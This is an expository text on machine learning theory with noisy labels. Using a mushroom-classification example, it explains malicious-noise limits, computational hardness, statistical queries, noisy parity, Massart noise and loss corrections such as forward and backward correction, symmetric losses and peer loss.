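Under malicious noise, the adversary can replace the object as well as its label. Kearns and Li proved that if a learner must achieve a clean risk below ε for every distribution of objects, it cannot tolerate a noise rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more, however much data or computing power it has. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 9.1%.

The proof, which Diochnos adapts to a single source of examples, needs only two kinds of object. Suppose 90% of mushrooms are common and 10% are rare. The class contains two rules that both label the common kind poisonous, but one labels the rare kind poisonous and the other labels it edible. A learner that mislabels the rare kind has a clean risk of at least 10%, so it fails.

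Whenever the coin lands heads, the adversary supplies a rare mushroom with the wrong label. If this happens for one example in eleven, a sample of 1,100 contains on average:

- 900 common mushrooms labelled "poisonous";
- 100 rare mushrooms with the correct label;
- 100 rare mushrooms with the wrong label.

Whichever of the two rules is true, the learner sees 100 rare mushrooms labelled "poisonous" and 100 labelled "edible". Both rules produce the same distribution of data, so the learner's chance of succeeding under one equals its chance of failing under the other. It therefore can't be right more than half the time under both.

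In general, if the rare kind makes up a share ε of the wood, correctly labelled rare examples appear at the rate (1 − η)ε and wrongly labelled ones at the rate η. The two rates are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). An adversary with more opportunities than this can leave some examples unchanged.

A label-only adversary couldn't do this, because it would have to wait for rare mushrooms to turn up and could change only a minority of their labels. An adversary that can replace objects can concentrate its errors on the part of the wood where the learner has least evidence. Achieving a lower error rate therefore also requires cleaner data. To get an error rate below 1%, a learner can't tolerate malicious noise above about 0.99%, whereas under random flips it could achieve the same accuracy at any noise rate below ½ by collecting more examples.

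The number of examples needed rises steeply even before the noise rate reaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that at a noise rate of ε/(1 + ε) − Δ, a learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is again the VC dimension. If ε = 0.1 and we ignore constant factors, the first term is 1,000 at a noise rate of about 8.1% and 100,000 at about 9.0%. In the wood with two kinds of mushroom, rare mushrooms get the correct label only slightly more often than the wrong one when the noise rate is just below the limit.

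The limit also assumes that the learner's final rule gives a definite answer for every object. A rule that tossed a fair coin for each rare mushroom would mislabel half of them on average. Its clean risk would be 5%, so it would meet the 10% target without identifying the correct label. For the adversary to defeat such rules with the same trick, the rare kind must make up 2ε of the mushrooms, which raises the critical rate to 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 16.7%. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a strategy that uses random answers to tolerate rates arbitrarily close to this higher limit, for the class of all possible labellings of d objects.

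## When can the rule be found in reasonable computing time?

The sample sizes for empirical risk minimisation don't account for the computing time needed to find the rule with the fewest disagreements. With ten yes-or-no features, a computer can check all 1,024 rules of the form "poisonous if it has any of these features". With 100 features, the learner needs only about seven times as many examples, but there are about 10³⁰ rules. Checking them all at a billion rules a second would take 40 trillion years. Whether a faster method exists depends on the class of rules and the kind of noise.

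### An easy search and a hard one

Diochnos compares two classes. In the first, the record lists n warning signs, and whether a mushroom is poisonous depends only on how many of them it has. Such a rule, called a *symmetric Boolean function*, is a list of n + 1 answers, one for each possible count, so there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules. Instead of trying them all, the learner groups the mushrooms by their number of warning signs and gives each group its majority label. No other rule in the class disagrees with fewer labels, because the answer for one group doesn't affect any other group. For 100 warning signs, the learner needs one pass through the data and 202 counters.

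The second class contains the *monotone conjunctions*, rules of the form "poisonous if it has all of these features". This class is only half as large, but Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is *NP-hard*. A polynomial-time method for it would also give polynomial-time methods for a large family of other problems, and nobody has found such a method for any of the hardest problems in that family.

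The proof turns another hard puzzle into a training set. Suppose a museum has n rooms joined by corridors and wants to post guards in as few rooms as possible, so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. This is the *vertex cover* problem, which is NP-hard. The training set has one feature for each room and contains:

- for each room, one mushroom labelled "poisonous" that has every feature except that room's;
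- for each corridor, n + 1 identical mushrooms labelled "edible" that lack only the features of the two rooms it joins.

The features listed in a conjunction stand for the rooms with guards. Each listed feature makes the rule wrong about one "poisonous" mushroom, the one that lacks that feature. If a corridor has no guard at either end, the rule misclassifies all n + 1 of that corridor's "edible" mushrooms, whereas putting a guard in every room causes only n errors. The best conjunction therefore corresponds to covering every corridor with as few guards as possible. With four rooms in a ring, guards in rooms 1 and 3 are enough, and the corresponding rule disagrees with 2 of the 24 labels.

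NP-hardness doesn't determine how long the search must take. Many computer scientists assumed that the time needed for 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of satisfying a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, grows exponentially with n. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, refuted this assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered. Its running time grows more slowly than any exponential, but this doesn't make it polynomial, so the result for conjunctions stands. The algorithm may have no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that a similar algorithm from OpenAI amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

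A hard search also doesn't necessarily make a class hard to learn. The museum puzzle depends on carefully arranged labels, which random flips are unlikely to produce. A learner can also find a good rule without minimising disagreements. If every label is correct, the learner can start with a conjunction of all the features and delete every feature that at least one poisonous mushroom lacks. A single wrong label can ruin this method, because an edible mushroom labelled "poisonous" may lack a feature that the true rule requires.

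Diochnos describes a fix, adapted from a textbook by Kearns and Vazirani, that bases each deletion on many examples. For each feature, the learner estimates the share of all mushrooms that are poisonous but lack it. If the true rule requires the feature, this share is zero, so the learner deletes only the features whose share is clearly above zero. The learner may wrongly keep a feature that almost every mushroom has, but the rule is then wrong only about the few mushrooms that lack it.

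### Learning from averages

The repaired method needs a share based on correct labels, but the learner has only noisy labels. Michael Kearns showed that the learner can recover such shares, and built a general theory on this result. In the *statistical query* model, the learner chooses a tolerance τ and a yes-or-no question about an object and its correct label, such as "does it lack a ring, and is it poisonous?". Instead of individual examples, it receives the share of objects for which the answer is yes, with an error of at most τ.

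*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives a procedure for answering statistical queries from randomly flipped labels. Suppose a teacher flips 20% of the labels on 1,000 mushrooms. 
Of the 1,000 mushrooms, 400 lack a ring, and the teacher has labelled 140 of those "poisonous".

1. Set aside the objects for which the label makes no difference. For the 600 mushrooms with rings the answer is no, whatever their labels, so noise can't affect it.
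2. For the other 400, a flipped label flips the answer. If a share P of them are truly poisonous, the teacher will label a share η + (1 − 2η)P "poisonous".
3. Solve for P. The observed share is 140/400 = 0.35, so P = (0.35 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.25.
4. Average the two groups according to their sizes. The result is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

The uncorrected figure would have been 14%. If the true rule had required a ring, the teacher would have labelled about 80 of the 400 as "poisonous" and the corrected share would have been close to zero, so the learner would have kept the feature.

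The correction divides by 1 − 2η, so it also magnifies sampling error. According to *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020), the number of examples needed for one query is of order log(1/δ)/((1 − 2η)²τ²). At a noise rate of 40%, this is 25 times as many as with correct labels. A learner that doesn't know η can run the algorithm with a series of closely spaced guesses and keep the rule that disagrees least with a fresh sample. This works because random flips don't change how the rules rank by error rate.

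Kearns proved that if an algorithm can learn a class from a polynomial number of statistical queries, each quick to evaluate and with a tolerance that isn't too small, then the class is also learnable in polynomial time from randomly flipped labels. The algorithm's designer doesn't have to consider noise. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman recall in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that few algorithms were provably noise-tolerant before this model, and that researchers could then adapt many existing ones to tolerate noise. Reyzin reports that Aslam and Decatur extended the theorem to malicious noise, where the tolerable rate is about ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is close to ε/(1 + ε), which no learner can exceed.

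### Parity

A *parity function* labels a mushroom "poisonous" if it has an odd number of the features on a secret list. If the list contains only ring and scales, the function is their exclusive-or. Without noise, a learner can find the list by combining examples. Suppose a mushroom with a ring and scales is edible and one with only scales is poisonous. They differ only in the ring, and their labels differ, so the ring must be on the list. In general, the learner can combine any two examples by keeping the features that exactly one of them has. The combination is labeled "poisonous" if the two labels differ and "edible" if they match. *Gaussian elimination*, the standard method for solving linear equations, combines examples systematically in this way and finds the whole list in polynomial time.

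Statistical queries can't replace this method. If the secret list consists of ring and scales, and all combinations of features are equally common, half of the mushrooms with rings are poisonous and so are half of those without. The same is true of scales, so asking about either feature alone reveals nothing. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all possible mushrooms, so every wrong list matches the labels on 50% of them, however close it is to the right one. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, and Reyzin explains that one query can eliminate only a few of them unless its tolerance is extremely small, so the total computing time grows exponentially with n.

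Noise defeats Gaussian elimination too. If the teacher flips a quarter of the labels, the combination of two examples has the right label when both labels are right or both are wrong, which happens 62.5% of the time. Blum and colleagues prove that a combination of s examples has the right label with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ.

With 60 features, Gaussian elimination typically combines about 30 examples to isolate one feature. The resulting label is right with a probability that exceeds ½ by less than one billionth.

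The learner could instead compare every possible list with the data. About 670 examples would be enough for 95% confidence, by the formula for comparing rules directly, but the learner would have to check 2⁶⁰ lists, more than a billion billion.

### Fewer combinations from more data

Blum and colleagues found a compromise that uses far more examples so that it can combine fewer of them. Suppose the 60 features form three blocks of 20, and the learner has about three million (3 × 2²⁰) random examples.

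1. Sort the examples by their last block. There are 2²⁰ possible patterns, so many examples share one.
2. In each group with the same pattern, pick one example, combine it with each of the others and discard it. The shared pattern cancels, so every new example has only zeros in its last block. This step loses at most 2²⁰ examples.
3. Do the same with the middle block. At least 2²⁰ examples remain, each a combination of four original ones, with nonzero entries only in the first block.
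4. Look for an example that has the first feature and no others. The first block has 2²⁰ possible patterns, so one turns up about 63% of the time. Its label shows whether the first feature is on the secret list.

At a noise rate of 25%, this label is correct with probability ½ + ½ × 0.5⁴ = 53%. A majority vote over several thousand repetitions with new data is reliable, and shifting the order of the features gives the rest of the list. The procedure needs tens of billions of examples, which is too many to collect in a wood but far fewer than the number of possible lists.

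With *a* blocks, each final example combines 2ᵃ⁻¹ original ones. Using more blocks makes each block shorter, so each run needs fewer examples, but the final labels become less reliable. Blum and colleagues balance these effects with about ½ log₂ n blocks. For any fixed noise rate, the algorithm then needs 2^(O(n/log n)) examples and steps, which is only slightly better than exponential. If the secret list can contain only the first log n × log log n features, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, whereas no efficient statistical query algorithm exists. Statistical queries therefore don't cover everything a learner can do under noise, although Reyzin calls this restricted class "admittedly artificial".

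Learning is also easier if the list of relevant features is short. With 100 features, there are 161,700 possible lists of three to check, compared with about 17 trillion lists of ten. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise (extended abstract)* gives learning algorithms for short lists and low noise rates. The algorithms are simple to implement and need only polynomial memory.

No polynomial-time algorithm is known for unrestricted lists. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) described the question as open in September, and Diochnos did the same in November, adding that most researchers believe the problem is hard.

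Cryptographers use this difficulty to protect messages. Two people who share a secret list can hide a message by adding it to the noisy labels of random objects. The recipient works out the true labels from the list, subtracts them and removes the remaining errors with an error-correcting code. An eavesdropper without the list would have to learn the parity function from noisy examples. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes systems built on this assumption, from shared-key methods like this one to public-key encryption.

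These systems are secure only if typical random instances are hard, and a problem can have some very hard instances while most are easy. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that random instances are hard if certain problems about decoding error-correcting codes are hard in the worst case. Their proof covers noise rates of n^(−α), where n is the number of features and α is any constant below 1. This includes the rate of about 1/√n (1% for 10,000 features) that Alekhnovich's public-key system needs, which earlier proofs of this kind could not reach. The worst-case hardness of those decoding problems is still unproved.

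### Linear rules under three kinds of noise

Theorists call a linear rule a *halfspace*, because its boundary divides the space of descriptions into two parts. If every label is correct and some linear rule fits them all, a learner can find such a rule in polynomial time. Reyzin notes that halfspaces are learnable from statistical queries, so by Kearns's theorem they are also learnable in polynomial time when labels are flipped at random.

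This argument fails under Massart noise, where each object has its own flip rate up to a bound η. The correction for ringless mushrooms subtracted 0.2 because the teacher flipped 20% of all labels. If ringless mushrooms had a different, unknown rate, the learner wouldn't know how much to subtract. Empirical risk minimisation needs no more examples than under random flips at the rate η, but it doesn't provide a fast way to search for the rule. Diakonikolas and colleagues trace the question of whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists back to Sloan in 1988. For three decades nobody knew an efficient method that did noticeably better than guessing on every distribution of objects, even for rules of the form "this feature, or that one".

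Their 2019 algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of features and 1/ε, and works for any distribution of objects. It returns a rule with a noisy risk of at most η + ε. This guarantee can be weak, because η is the highest flip rate of any object, while the true rule's noisy risk is the average flip rate. Suppose a mycologist mislabels 40% of difficult mushrooms and never errs on the others. With ε = 0.01, the algorithm guarantees a noisy risk of at most 41%, even if difficult mushrooms are rare and the true rule's noisy risk is therefore much lower.

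| Share of mushrooms that are difficult | Noisy risk of the true rule | Guaranteed noisy risk | Highest clean risk the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 41% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 41% | 61% |
| 5% | 2% | 41% | 43% |

If every mushroom is difficult, the noise is the same as random flips and the guarantee is nearly the best possible. If only 5% are difficult, the mycologist's labels are 98% correct, yet a rule could meet the guarantee and still be wrong about 43% of the mushrooms. It could misclassify all the difficult ones, which adds only 1 percentage point to its noisy risk, plus easy ones that make up 38% of all mushrooms. The guarantee doesn't rule out these worst cases, but the algorithm may do much better on a particular data set.

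There is good evidence that no efficient algorithm can close this gap for every distribution. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) cites three papers from 2022 as showing that the problem is computationally intractable. Two of them prove that statistical query algorithms can't efficiently get much below η, even when the true rule disagrees with almost none of the labels. These limits don't rule out a method that works with individual examples, as Gaussian elimination does for parity. The third paper makes such a method less likely by deriving a similar limit, up to a constant factor, for all polynomial-time algorithms, assuming that *learning with errors*, a relative of noisy parity, is hard. According to *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026), learning with errors replaces arithmetic on 0 and 1 with arithmetic modulo a larger number q, and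 flips with small numerical errors.

The intractability applies to learners that must work for every distribution of objects. According to *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020), polynomial-time algorithms can recover the true halfspace to any desired accuracy when the objects are spread uniformly over a sphere. The paper's goal is to obtain similar guarantees for a broader family of distributions. Users seldom know whether real data meet such a condition, so in *testable learning* the algorithm checks the data first and may decline to return a rule. The accuracy guarantee must hold for any rule it returns, even if the assumption about the distribution is false. If the assumption is true, the algorithm must return a rule with high probability.

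If the labels can be arbitrary, as in the agnostic model, the learner aims for a noisy risk within ε of the best linear rule's. Diochnos notes that finding a linear rule is NP-hard even if it only has to compete with the best conjunction. This follows from a theorem that finding a linear rule that agrees with 51% of the labels is NP-hard even if some conjunction agrees with 99% of them. Conjunctions are easy to learn from statistical queries under random flips, but Reyzin reports that statistical queries aren't enough to learn them in the agnostic model.

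Here too, knowing the distribution helps. In 2005, Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio gave an algorithm for the case where the features are yes-or-no and all combinations are equally common. It gets within ε of the optimum in time n^(poly(1/ε)), where n is the number of features and poly(1/ε) is some polynomial in 1/ε. If that polynomial were 1/ε², then at ε = 0.1 doubling the number of features would multiply the running time by 2¹⁰⁰.

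*Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) reduced the time to poly(n) + 2^(poly(1/ε)), so greater accuracy no longer raises the power of n. This algorithm must choose objects and ask for their labels, but a teacher may be unable to label a combination of features that no real mushroom has. The paper also gives a version that uses only random examples. It takes about as long as the 2005 algorithm, apart from an added term that depends only on ε, but unlike that algorithm, it always returns a linear rule.

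## Can training be corrected for the noise?

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take too long, so most practical learners minimise a smoother quantity, the average loss. A *loss function* ℓ(t, y) is a penalty for making the prediction t when the label is y. The usual choice, *cross-entropy*, is −ln u, where u is the probability that the model gave to the label. Wrong labels distort the average loss, but changing the loss function can cancel the distortion if the noise rates are known. Finding the noise rates is harder, and there is a serious argument for ignoring the noise instead.

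### A loss that cancels the flips

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume class-conditional noise with known rates. They look for a replacement loss ℓ̃ whose average over the teacher's flips equals the loss on the correct label. Suppose a teacher misses 30% of poisonous mushrooms and raises a false alarm on 10% of edible ones, so η₊ = 0.3 and η₋ = 0.1. Each kind of mushroom gives one equation:

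- poisonous: 0.7 ℓ̃(t, 1) + 0.3 ℓ̃(t, 0) = ℓ(t, 1);
- edible: 0.1 ℓ̃(t, 1) + 0.9 ℓ̃(t, 0) = ℓ(t, 0).

The solution is

ℓ̃(t, 1) = 1.5 ℓ(t, 1) − 0.5 ℓ(t, 0) and ℓ̃(t, 0) = (7/6) ℓ(t, 0) − (1/6) ℓ(t, 1).

An example labelled "poisonous" gets 1.5 times its loss as a poisonous mushroom, minus half its loss as an edible one. For a mushroom that really is poisonous, the terms in ℓ(t, 0) average to −0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 7/6 = 0, and those in ℓ(t, 1) to 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1/6 = 1, which leaves the clean loss. The general formula for a positive label is

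ℓ̃(t, 1) = [(1 − η₋) ℓ(t, 1) − η₊ ℓ(t, 0)] / (1 − η₊ − η₋),

and exchanging the classes gives the formula for a negative one.

The negative weight makes the average correct but the individual losses more variable. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a rule that correctly calls a poisonous mushroom poisonous has a clean loss of 0. Its corrected loss is −0.5 with probability 0.7 and about 1.17 with probability 0.3, a standard deviation of 0.76. For a second teacher with error rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the weights on a positive example would be 6 and −5. The main term in Natarajan and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − η₊ − η₋), so for linear rules the number of examples needed grows with the square of that factor. The first teacher requires about 3 times as many examples as clean labels would, and the second requires 100 times as many.

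Negative weights can also make the loss harder to minimize. A *convex* loss is bowl-shaped, so a learner that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a local dip, but subtracting one convex loss from another may give a loss that isn't convex. Natarajan and colleagues show that the corrected loss stays convex if ℓ(t, 1) and ℓ(t, 0) have the same curvature at every t. The weights 1.5 and −0.5 add up to 1, so the curvature doesn't change. The loss in logistic regression meets this condition, but the usual loss for support vector machines doesn't.

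The same paper gives a method without negative weights. It weights each disagreement with a positive label by 1 − α and each disagreement with a negative label by α, where α = (1 − η₊ + η₋)/2. With "poisonous" as the positive label, α is 0.2 for the optimistic teacher, who called 60 of 100 poisonous mushrooms edible. The true rule disagrees with 60 "edible" labels, for a total loss of 60 × 0.2 = 12. "Everything is edible" disagrees with 40 "poisonous" labels, for a total loss of 40 × 0.8 = 32. The learner now picks the true rule, whereas plain empirical risk minimisation picked "everything is edible".

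Natarajan and colleagues suggest tuning α on held-back examples when the noise rates are unknown. But if the optimistic teacher labelled those examples and the tuning counts all disagreements equally, it will again favour "everything is edible".

### More than two classes

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to any number of classes with the transition matrix T. Its *backward correction* multiplies the list of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of T. For the collector who confuses chanterelles with false chanterelles, the rows of T were (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The corrected loss for a specimen labelled "chanterelle" is therefore 1.4 times its loss as a chanterelle minus 0.4 times its loss as a false chanterelle, while a specimen labelled "fly agaric" keeps its ordinary loss.

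*Forward correction* changes the predictions instead. If the model gives a specimen a 90% chance of being a chanterelle and a 10% chance of being a false chanterelle, the probability that the collector labels it "chanterelle" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Training compares this 75% with the collector's label. At test time, the user drops the matrix and uses the 90%.

Forward correction has a weaker theoretical guarantee than backward correction. Backward correction gives the right average loss for every prediction, while forward correction only ensures that the best model is the same as with clean labels, provided the network is flexible enough to express it. Yet forward correction usually did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments. They suspect that the matrix inversion or the changed shape of the loss hurts backward correction. With cross-entropy, backward correction's negative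 weight also lets the loss on a single example fall without limit as the model grows more confident, which is a problem if the network can memorise its training set.

*A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) extends the idea to *reconstructible* corruptions. A corruption is reconstructible if some linear operation undoes its effect on the distribution of the data, and the same operation then yields a corrected loss. The corrupted labels needn't be of the same kind as the true ones. A teacher might leave some mushrooms unlabelled, or give a list of possible species that always includes the right one. The sampling term in the paper's bound is proportional to the largest value of the corrected loss, which gives a rough estimate of how much data is needed. If labels are flipped at random with probability 40% and the loss is 0 or 1, that value is 0.6/0.2 =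 3, so achieving the same bound takes nine times as many examples as with clean labels. The theory assumes that the corruption is known and doesn't cover errors that depend on the object.

### Where the matrix comes from

The simplest way to estimate T is from a sample of objects that somebody has labelled carefully. Without one, most methods look for *anchor points*, objects that certainly belong to one class. A mushroom that is certainly a chanterelle gets the label "chanterelle" 80% of the time and "false chanterelle" 20% of the time, so the first row of T consists of these two probabilities. Patrini and colleagues train a network on the noisy labels, find the object to which it most confidently gives each label, and use the network's outputs for that object as the corresponding row.

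The estimate was the weak point. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after relabelling 60% of trucks as cars, birds as aeroplanes, deer as horses, cats as dogs and dogs as cats. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they relabelled 60% of each class as a related class.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected cross-entropy | 53.6% | 17.1% |
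| Backward, true matrix | 74.3% | 36.8% |
| Forward, true matrix | 87.6% | 68.4% |
| Backward, estimated matrix | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| Forward, estimated matrix | 77.6% | 15.9% |

Forward correction with the true matrix came close to the accuracy of training on clean labels, which was 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and 68.5% on CIFAR-100. With an estimated matrix, it lost ten points on CIFAR-10 and everything on CIFAR-100. Each result comes from a single run, but the gaps are large. On a million clothing photographs with natural label errors, forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%, even though the matrix came from 50,000 carefully labelled images. Training on those 50,000 images alone gave 75.2%.

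Anchor points may not exist, particularly when the feature mapping is lossy. For two classes, the share of positive labels at a description z is η₋ + (1 − η₊ − η₋) p(z), which can't be less than η₋. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, use bounds of this kind to estimate the rates, but the lowest share equals η₋ only if some description is never poisonous. They then weight each example by the ratio of its label's probability without noise to its probability with noise, which works with any of the usual loss functions.

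In the earlier example of the wood, the record contained only colour, and 30% of brown and 80% of red mushrooms were poisonous. A teacher with error rates η₊ = 0.3 and η₋ = 0.1 labels 28% of the brown ones and 58% of the red ones "poisonous". Estimating the rates from these extremes gives η₋ = 0.28 and η₊ = 0.42. Correcting with those estimates makes every red mushroom poisonous and every brown one edible, because they count all the uncertainty caused by the missing smell as teacher error.

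Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, work out when such an estimate is right. They were motivated by a detector that has to tell neutrons from gamma rays. Nobody can collect a pure sample of neutrons for it, because the fission that produces them also emits gamma rays. Besides a limit on the total noise, they require *mutual irreducibility*: neither class's distribution over descriptions is a mixture of the other class's distribution and something else. This is weaker than requiring anchor points. Two bell curves with the same spread and different centres satisfy it, because the odds in favour of each class grow without limit towards one end, although no point belongs to either class with certainty. If one curve is wider, the condition fails, because the odds against the wider class can't exceed some maximum.

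They also prove that for any two distinct noisy distributions, exactly one explanation meets both conditions, and it is the one with the most label noise. The colour-only estimate is an example of such an explanation. A method that must work for every distribution, treat the classes alike and behave stably has to return this explanation, so the choice isn't arbitrary. It can still be wrong, as it is for the mushrooms, and the error won't show in the data. *A Holistic View of Label Noise Transition Matrix in Deep Learning*, by Lin, Pi and colleagues, similarly describes estimators with and without anchor points as searches for the smallest matrix whose rows enclose all the observed label probabilities. In the wood, the smallest interval that encloses the two shares runs from 0.28 to 0.58, while the true interval runs from 0.1 to 0.7.

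### One label per object is not enough

Correcting for noise requires some assumption because there are more unknowns than observations. With n descriptions and class-conditional noise, the learner observes n shares of positive labels but has to find n values of p(z) and two noise rates. One anchor point for each class supplies the two missing equations. If the rates depend on the object, each description has three unknowns and only one observed share.

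*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) proves that three labels per object are sufficient and, in general, necessary to identify the matrix at a given description, apart from the names of the classes. If 70% of single labels are positive, for example, every object may be positive and the teacher wrong 30% of the time, or 70% of objects may be positive and the teacher may miss 10% of those and mislabel 23.3% of the rest. Three labels per object distinguish these cases, because all three would be positive for 0.7³ = 34% of objects in the first and 0.7 × 0.9³ + 0.3 × 0.233³ = 51% in the second. The labels must be informative, and their errors must be independent once the object and its true class are fixed. The errors aren't independent if the three labellers share a misconception.

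Methods that have only one label per object need substitutes for the other two. One method uses the labels of the object's two nearest neighbours, assuming that all three objects have the same true class and the same noise rates. Liu and colleagues report that more than 99% of objects share a class with their neighbours if the features come from a network trained on clean labels, but only around 80% do if it was trained on noisy ones. Features can also replace the missing labels if they are independent of one another within each class. In tests on CIFAR-10 with class-dependent label errors at a rate of 0.3, using features from a method designed to produce this independence without using the labels reduced the average error in an entry of the estimated matrix from 14.5 percentage points to 3.7.

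### Losses that need no noise rates

Some loss functions are robust without any correction. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss *symmetric* if its values over all k possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the prediction. When a label is wrong with probability η and all the wrong labels are equally likely,

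noisy risk = Cη/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) × clean risk,

with both risks now measured by the loss. For two classes and a loss of 0 or 1, this is the identity that made random flips harmless to the order of the rules. The factor is positive as long as η < (k − 1)/k, so with ten classes a symmetric loss tolerates anything under 90% wrong labels.

Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, because its sum over the possible labels depends on the prediction. With two classes, the sum is 1.39 when the model gives one class a probability of 50%, and 4.6 when it gives one class 99%. Absolute error is symmetric. Up to a constant factor it equals 1 − u, where u is the probability the model gives to the label, and this always adds up to k − 1 over k classes.

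Noise-robust losses such as absolute error slow learning. When the model gives a label a probability of only 1%, the gradient that raises that label's score has a magnitude of 0.99 under cross-entropy and about 0.01 under absolute error. The smaller gradient protects the model from wrong labels, which tend to get low probabilities, but it also makes the model neglect correct labels on difficult objects. Patrini and colleagues saw this effect on CIFAR-100 without added noise, where two robust losses reached 50.9% and 58.2% accuracy, against 68.5% for cross-entropy.

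In 2018 Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise, *generalised cross-entropy*, with the loss (1 − u^q)/q. It approaches cross-entropy as q falls to 0 and equals absolute error at q = 1. At q = ½ the force in the example is about 0.1. The user gives up exact symmetry and has to choose q. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes other methods, such as averaging a robust loss with cross-entropy, or dividing any positive loss by the sum of its values over all labels, which makes it symmetric. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making ordinary losses symmetric. Applied to generalised cross-entropy, it produces a family that runs from absolute error to the "unhinged" loss, which is linear in the model's scores. This family has shown promising results on artificial and natural noise.

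Another drawback of symmetric losses is that the model doesn't learn accurate probabilities. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that with losses such as cross-entropy, the model learns the probabilities of the noisy labels. Suppose 30% of brown mushrooms are poisonous and a teacher flips 20% of labels at random. A model trained with cross-entropy predicts a 38% chance that a brown mushroom is poisonous. A model trained with absolute error, a symmetric loss, predicts 0%, because the loss is lowest when the model is fully confident in the majority label. Forward correction with the right matrix recovers the true 30%.

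The guarantees also weaken when the errors are uneven. For class-conditional noise, the guarantee from Ghosh and colleagues requires a minimum clean risk of zero, a bounded loss, and a correct label that is more probable than any particular wrong one. The last condition rules out the optimistic teacher. If the noise rate varies between objects, up to η_max, and the lowest clean risk is ρ, they guarantee a clean risk of at most ρ/(1 − kη_max/(k − 1)). With colour as the only feature, ρ = 0.26, so at η_max = 0.4 the bound on the error rate is 130%, which is uninformative.

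*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) handles class-conditional noise without requiring the noise rates. Peer loss is the ordinary loss on an example minus the loss from pairing the prediction for one random object with the label of another, so a rule gains nothing by matching the labels' overall frequencies. The true rule disagrees with 6% of the optimistic teacher's labels and would disagree with 13.2% if they were shuffled, giving a peer loss of −7.2 points. The rule "everything is edible" disagrees with 4% either way, so its peer loss is 0, which is higher than the true rule's.

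For a loss of 0 or 1, class-conditional noise multiplies every rule's peer loss score by 1 − η₊ − η₋, so the noise rates don't affect how the rules rank. But that ranking is by balanced error, so when no available rule is perfect, minimizing peer loss may not select the one with the fewest mistakes.

### The case for ignoring the noise

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, argue that a learner can often do without any of this. They measure how much of the evidence for the right answer survives in the labels. For two classes, the *relative signal strength* at a description is

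(share of positive labels − ½) / (p(z) − ½),

or 0 if this is negative. Among the red mushrooms, 80% were poisonous, and a teacher who missed 30% of those labelled 56% "poisonous". The strength is 0.06/0.3 = 0.2. With more classes, the definition compares the leading class's margin over each rival in the noisy labels with its margin in the true ones, and takes the smallest ratio.

Suppose the strength exceeds κ for all but a share ε of the objects, and there are K classes and m examples. Zhu and colleagues prove that plain empirical risk minimisation on the noisy labels has an expected excess clean risk of at most

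ε + a term of order (1/κ)√(V/m), ignoring logarithms,

where V extends the VC dimension to many classes. They also prove that no learner can guarantee less than (1 − 1/K)ε plus a term of order (1/κ)√(1/m). Where the signal is weak, the labels may point to the wrong class and nothing in the data gives this away. Where it is strong, ignoring the noise costs only extra examples. In a simulation with handwritten digits, an ordinary network trained on randomly wrong labels was right 97% of the time with 60% of labels wrong and 85% with 85% wrong. At 90%, the limit for ten classes, its accuracy collapsed to 9%.

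Large networks trained from scratch on noisy labels usually do much worse than this because they memorise the errors. Zhu and colleagues therefore take features from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and fit only a linear classifier to the noisy labels. They tested this on CIFAR-N, the CIFAR photographs with labels from human annotators. In its worst set of labels for CIFAR-10, 40% are wrong.

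| Method | CIFAR-10N, worst labels | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| The same, trained on correct labels | 99.3% | 92.9% |
| Linear classifier on features learned from CIFAR images only | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| ProMix, a leading method built for noisy labels | 96.3% | 73.8% |

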